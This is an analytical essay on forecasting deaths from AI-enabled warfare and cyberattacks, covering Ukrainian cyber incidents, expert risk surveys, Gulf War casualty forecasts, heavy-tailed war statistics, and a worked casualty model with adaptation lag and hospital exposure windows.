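### Cyber operations in war

Cyber operations have killed few people directly in wars, as far as anyone knows. In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for up to six hours. In January 2024, an attack left more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv without heating for almost two days in freezing weather. Neither attack has a confirmed death toll. In December 2023, an attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, cut off millions of customers and disrupted air-raid warnings in some areas. If someone died because a warning did not arrive, the death would be recorded as caused by a missile.

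Hackers also gather intelligence for strikes. Ukraine's security service said in January 2024 that Russia had taken over two cameras in Kyiv to observe air defenses during a missile attack. Such operations may be the deadliest use of hacking in war, but nobody can work out how many of the victims would have lived without the hacking.

Kostyuk and Zhukov (2019), in *Invisible Digital Front*, compared the timing of cyberattacks and fighting in eastern Ukraine and found that the attacks had no discernible effect on the battlefield. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, agrees that cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting effects. Attackers could not confidently predict what an operation would do, secrecy rules hampered them, and they had too few experts for large operations. Sulmeyer expects AI to change this mainly by easing the shortage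 of experts. If that is right, the low death toll from cyberattacks so far is weak evidence about future wars, because it partly reflects a shortage that AI would ease.

### Why counts of disruptions do not forecast deaths

Multiplying the number of expected attacks by an average number of deaths per attack would give an unreliable forecast, as it did when the British Air Staff applied the same method to tons of bombs. In February 2021 a winter storm cut power to about 4.5 million Texas homes, many of them for days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, or about 55 per million homes that lost power. At that rate, the Ukrainian outage of 2015 would have killed about 12 people. No deaths are known, though a dozen extra deaths would be hard to detect. The Ukrainian outage was much shorter, and the Texas count includes storm deaths that had nothing to do with electricity.

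Counts of attacks are also incomplete because companies often keep attacks quiet. They don't reflect severity either, since a locked payroll system and a locked intensive care unit each count as one attack.

Simultaneous attacks make averages even less useful. Suppose a region has ten equally busy hospitals and ransomware closes one. If its patients spread evenly, each of the other nine has 11 percent more work. If five close, the remaining five have twice as many patients as usual. Five times as many attacks therefore create nine times as much extra work for each open hospital, which may have no spare beds left. Criminals have mostly attacked hospitals one system at a time, so an average taken from their attacks would be little help in forecasting the harm if a wartime enemy tried to close them all at once.

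## Building and correcting forecasts of AI-enabled conflict

Few published forecasts of AI-enabled war or cyberattack estimate deaths. Most give the probability of an event, and hardly any of them model how fast people adapt. A forecaster who wants a death estimate has to build it from parts.

### What existing forecasts measure

Expert panels mostly estimate the chance that harm will cross a threshold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 70 percent. A cyberattack that killed nobody could meet this threshold through financial damage alone, so forecasters can't convert these probabilities into a death toll.

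MIT researchers surveyed 272 experts about larger catastrophes, defined in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the experts saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 18 kinds of AI risk. They put the chance from weapons and cyberattacks above 10 percent even with practical precautions.

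The two panels' estimates are hard to reconcile. The first panel's experts gave a one-in-four chance that their smaller event would happen by 2031 if it happened at all, which makes the overall chance by then about 15 percent. But if 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 percent. The risks overlap and the MIT definition is broader in some ways, but the gap is too large to treat either figure as a settled starting point.

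Questions on forecasting platforms are narrower. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Estonia, Latvia, and/or Lithuania before 1 April 2027?* also gives a consensus probability of 6 percent, as of late 2025, that a Russian cyberattack on energy or transport in a NATO country would cause physical damage or casualties by April 2027. On Metaculus (2025), the median estimate from 17 people was that a G-20 member would first field lethal AI weapons that need no human approval in May 2031.

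The way a group combines its members' estimates also affects its forecast. For one possible precursor of existential risk, three members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) gave 10, 2 and 0.8 percent. The group reported a geometric mean of 2.6 percent, while the ordinary average is 4.3 percent.

Statistical models forecast conflict deaths, but not deaths due to AI. AllMind AI's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* reports a forecast of 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine in 2026 from VIEWS, a system run by researchers in Oslo and Uppsala. Meduza and Mediazona's total implies about 13,000 Russian deaths a month. At that rate, Russian deaths alone would reach the forecast total in little more than two months. VIEWS is conservative by design, and the data behind such models include only deaths that researchers could document.

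von der Maase (2025), in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, forecasts deaths up to 36 months ahead for squares of land about 55 kilometers wide, using only past conflict data. A new weapon would affect these forecasts only after it had begun to change the death counts.

Analysts can use war games to estimate losses in a war that has never happened. In a 2023 game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, CSIS estimated that about 3,200 Americans would die in three weeks. Players can change their tactics between moves, but three simulated weeks are too short to show an army retraining.

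The August 2026 paper *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, by Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, examines how smaller wars could lead to larger catastrophes. For terrorism, it multiplies the rate of attempts by their success rate and severity, but it estimates only whether each term is likely to rise or fall. It treats direct deaths from the smaller wars as a background assumption.

| Forecast | Period | Deaths | Adaptation |
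|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | To 2050 for the smaller event | Threshold of 50, or a financial loss | Only in forecasters' written reasons |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Five years | Threshold of a million, or other harms | A scenario with precautions |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | To April 2027 | No count | Not modeled |
| Metaculus | Date of first use | No count | Not modeled |
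| VIEWS | 2026 | Battle deaths from all causes | No separate term |
| von der Maase | Up to 36 months | Conflict deaths from all causes | No separate term |
| CSIS war game | Three weeks | Military deaths | Players' choices |
| *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* | No fixed date | No count | No measured speed |

### The Gulf War forecasts

The 1991 Gulf War is a useful test because many people published casualty forecasts before it began. The figures below come from The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) and Anderson's *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (2020). Third Army was the American army headquarters for the campaign.

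| Forecaster | American casualties | Killed | Expected length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Army | 20,000 in the first five days | – | 3–4 weeks |
| Barry Posen | 4,000–10,000 | 1,000 in the lower case | About 20 days |
| Joshua Epstein | 3,000–16,000 | 1,049–4,136 | 15–21 days |
| Trevor Dupuy, January 1991 | 3,337 | 590 | 30–42 days |
| John Mearsheimer | – | Under 1,000 | A week or less |
| Actual ground campaign | 519 | 102 | 100 hours |

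The US Department of Defense counts 147 battle deaths for the whole war, which included more than five weeks of bombing before the ground attack.

Third Army expected 4,000 casualties a day, about 32 times the actual rate of 125. Dupuy's daily rate, between 79 and 111, was slightly too low, but his total was more than six times too high because he overestimated how long the war would last. Anderson scales Dupuy's forecast to five days and gets 540 casualties, within 4 percent of the outcome, but nobody could have made that correction before the war.

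Army planners had a table of daily loss rates that varied by type of unit and operation but not by the quality of the enemy. For a division attacking a fortified zone, it listed losses of 6.3 percent on the first day and 3.2 percent on each later day, or about 19 percent over five days. For an ordinary defended position, the five-day loss was 11.4 percent. Among the roughly 150,000 soldiers in American divisions, that would mean 28,700 casualties against a fortified zone and 17,100 against an ordinary position. Third Army's forecast lies between these totals, though its planners may have reached it another way.

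Epstein blamed his model's inputs, because the Iraqis had hardly resisted. "If war doesn't happen, the model doesn't apply," he told The Seattle Times (*Prophets And Losses*, 1991). But a forecaster also needed to estimate whether the enemy would fight. Other forecasts assumed the wrong campaign. The Center for Defense Information predicted at least 10,000 deaths in a 12-week drive to Baghdad (Los Angeles Times, 1991), but the coalition never went there.

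Good historical data would not have fully solved the problem. *Ground Forces Battle Casualty Rate Patterns* (Kuhn 1992) compiled casualty rates from the Second World War onward. Even the rate from the most successful earlier offensive in this record implied about 4,500 American casualties, but the actual number was about 13 percent of that.

The forecasts still had some value. Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam* notes that independent scholars were generally closer than the Pentagon and that nearly all of them expected a short, decisive war. But overestimates also led the military to overprepare. The Army Reserve readied 10,000 hospital beds, and the armed forces later canceled more than $300 million in contracts for supplies and fuel.

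### Why the average war is a poor guide

In 1998, Helmbold projected that the deadliest interstate war to start between 2000 and 2010 would kill about 200,000 people in battle, with a range of 100,000 to 600,000. Helmbold assumed that wars would follow the same statistical pattern as in 1820–1979.

The clearest war between states in that decade was the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The invasion itself killed perhaps 10,000 soldiers, a tenth of the low end of Helmbold's range. But Helmbold required only one side to be a state. If the whole war in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2021 counts as one interstate war, its toll of more than 100,000 fighters is just inside the range. So whether the projection failed depends on how the fighting is divided into separate wars.

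Helmbold had better evidence for the number of wars than for their size. Interstate wars had started at a steady average of 0.7 a year, in a pattern consistent with independent random events. At that rate, about half of all years should have no new war, and 80 of the 160 years in the data had none. The size of wars varies far more. In Ukraine, Russian deaths alone have passed 600,000, if Meduza and Mediazona's total is right.

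Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme cases are much more common than they would be on a bell curve. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, estimated in 2018 that the chance of a large interstate war exceeding a given death toll is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that toll, so a toll 100 times as high is only about ten times less likely to be exceeded.

Suppose wars follow this rule and kill between 10,000 and 10 million people each. The median war then kills about 38,000, but the average is about 316,000. Raising the maximum to 100 million barely changes the median but more than triples the average, to a million. The average therefore depends mostly on wars so large that they may never have happened.

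A single expected number of deaths is misleading. A forecast should give a typical outcome, the chance that deaths exceed each of several thresholds, and the assumption it uses about the largest war.

### A forecast step by step

The following invented forecast covers the soldiers on one side. Their opponents need a separate calculation.

1. Probability of war. Assume 10 percent over the forecast period. Surveys such as Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), which asked nearly 450 experts about the next decade, can suggest which wars to consider. Small changes in diplomacy can matter a great deal. If governments defuse 90 percent of crises instead of 95, twice as many crises become wars.
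2. Force size. Assume 300,000 soldiers, with replacements keeping the number constant.
3. Base casualty rate. Assume 0.1 percent a day. Peak rates are much higher, but they don't last. Kuhn finds that armies on a continuous front lost 0.6 to 1.4 percent of their divisional soldiers a day in their worst ten-day periods. At 1 percent a day for 180 days, this force would have 540,000 casualties.
4. AI multiplier. Assume that AI doubles the rate at first. This is the least certain step. Kuhn found no rise in casualty rates for comparable operations since 1945, despite better weapons, so the true multiplier could be close to one. A base rate taken from Ukraine already includes the effect of drones, and multiplying for them again would count them twice.
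5. Adaptation time. Assume that τ, the time constant for the fall in extra casualties, is either 30 or 180 days.
6. Duration. Try both 180 and 720 days.
7. Share who die. Assume one death per four casualties. The estimates for Russian soldiers in Ukraine run from about 30 to 45 percent.
8. Civilian deaths. Calculate these separately. With 100 strikes a day and one civilian death per five strikes, 3,600 civilians die in 180 days and 14,400 in 720. Daponte (2006), in *A Case Study in Estimating Casualties from War and Its Aftermath*, also counts deaths from postwar violence and from damage to infrastructure, which strike counts leave out.

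In the shorter war with fast adaptation, the decay formula gives 54,000 ordinary casualties and about 9,000 extra ones. A quarter of these 63,000 people die, or about 15,700. The table gives military deaths for the other cases.

| Duration | No AI effect | τ = 30 days | τ = 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 13,500 | 15,700 | 22,000 |
| 720 days | 54,000 | 56,300 | 67,300 |

The length of the war affects the death toll more than the lag does here. Adapting six times as slowly adds 6,300 deaths in the shorter war, while making the war four times as long adds about 45,000 when adaptation is slow.

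That result depends on the modest multiplier. If AI raised the casualty rate tenfold at first, the lag would matter more than the duration. The 180-day war would kill about 33,700 soldiers with fast adaptation and 90,300 with slow adaptation, while a 720-day war with fast adaptation would kill 74,300.

The estimate for the longer war also assumes that the enemy surprises the army only once. If a new threat restored the full doubling every 180 days, the slow army would lose about 88,100 soldiers over 720 days instead of 67,300. If 40 percent of casualties died instead of 25 percent, deaths in the shorter war with slow adaptation would rise from 22,000 to 35,300, a bigger change than the one between fast and slow adaptation.

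The last step is to multiply the expected deaths in a war by the probability of war. Suppose that adaptation is slow and that a war, if it comes, has a 70 percent chance of lasting 180 days and a 30 percent chance of lasting 720. Such a war would kill about 35,600 people on average. If the chance of war is 10 percent, expected deaths are 3,560, although the most likely outcome is no war and no deaths.

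Adding a 0.5 percent chance of a much larger war, in which 2 million of the same side's soldiers die, raises expected deaths by 10,000, almost three times as much as all the other cases contribute combined. Losses on that scale are plausible, since about 2 million German soldiers died in the First World War.

### Changing the method for cyber conflict

A cyber forecast starts with the people who depend on a service instead of the soldiers in a theater. Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* defines risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence. For one flaw in software that many organizations use, this becomes

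**deaths = organizations exposed × chance of a successful attack during the exposure window × extra deaths per attack**

Suppose that 1,000 hospitals use the software and that attackers have a 0.5 percent chance each day of disrupting any hospital that has not installed the patch. They would disrupt about 44 hospitals in an exposure window of nine days and about 190 in a window of 42 days. If each disruption causes one extra death, the number of extra deaths is the same as the number of hospitals disrupted.

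The lag matters more here than in the army example, because a hospital that installs the patch is safe from this flaw, while soldiers who have adapted to a new weapon still die from older weapons.

The last term rises when many hospitals lose service at once. If each of the 190 disruptions caused three deaths instead of one, the total would be 570. Cyber losses can also be heavy-tailed, because a single flaw exposes every organization that uses the same software. If such a flaw has a one-in-ten chance of appearing, expected deaths are 57, but the actual number would be either zero or several hundred.

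Forecasting platforms can help estimate the probability of an attack, but their questions rarely match the quantity a forecaster needs. The 6 percent estimate for a Russian attack includes attacks that cause physical damage but no casualties, so the chance of a fatal attack must be lower. In wartime, a forecaster also has to avoid counting the same death under both cyberattacks and strikes.

### What should change a forecast

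A forecaster should decide in advance which observations would change each term of the forecast. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* suggests watching the quality of public information, the time leaders have to decide, how threatened great powers feel, the spread of AI capabilities and the erosion of norms. The table combines some of these with signs of adaptation.

| Observation | Term to change |
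|---|---|
| Leaders have less time to decide, or rivals stop communicating | Raise the probability of war |
| More exposed units have trained with a working countermeasure | Lower τ |
| The enemy introduces new weapons or software more often | Shorten the time between threats |
| Evacuation of the wounded takes longer | Raise the share who die |
| Whole units surrender without much fighting | Lower the duration |
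| Commanders relax targeting rules or ignore warnings about old data | Raise civilian deaths per strike |
| Organizations install patches faster | Shorten the exposure window |
| More groups can carry out attacks that once required experts | Raise the number of cyberattacks |

Once a capability starts to spread, it can spread quickly. The same paper reports that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. So far, the groups involved in such transfers have passed on human skill, not AI expertise.

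Forecasters can also use early casualty reports to distinguish fast from slow adaptation. In the worked example, the army starts with 600 casualties a day. After 60 days it should have about 340 a day if τ is 30 days, and about 515 if τ is 180 days. A report of 500 would favor slow adaptation, provided the amount of fighting had stayed the same. If the army had halved its attacks, its casualties could have fallen without any learning. Forecasters therefore need to know the number of attacks as well as the number of casualties.

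### Whether rapid AI progress makes old lags irrelevant

HERO's 20-year lag is a poor forecast for software that changes every few weeks. AI might also advance faster than any technology in the historical record. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically. The Federation of American Scientists describes one view in which AI is a powerful technology spreading through fallible institutions, and another in which it becomes increasingly autonomous and hard to control. The history of doctrinal lag is more relevant to the first view.

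The worked forecast needs an estimate of how long the slowest necessary step will take, not the 20-year figure. That step may be training soldiers, replacing equipment or correcting a database. AI can speed up some of these steps, but it can also produce new threats before people have dealt with the last ones. If a new threat arrived every 30 days and τ stayed at 180, the 180-day war would kill about 25,900 soldiers instead of 22,000.

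Even an army that never adapted would lose only 27,000, because the multiplier is two. Faster progress could therefore make the forecast wrong by much more if it raised the multiplier than if it lengthened the lag. Old casualty data provide little evidence of how high the multiplier could go, especially if armies begin to use weapons that select and attack targets without human approval.

The Forecasting Research Institute handled uncertainty about the pace of AI progress by asking its panel about slow and rapid progress separately. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1 percent with slow progress and 5 percent with rapid progress. A casualty forecast can likewise use a separate multiplier and adaptation time for each case. Averaging the two too early would obscure the results for rapid progress, where historical experience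 is least useful.
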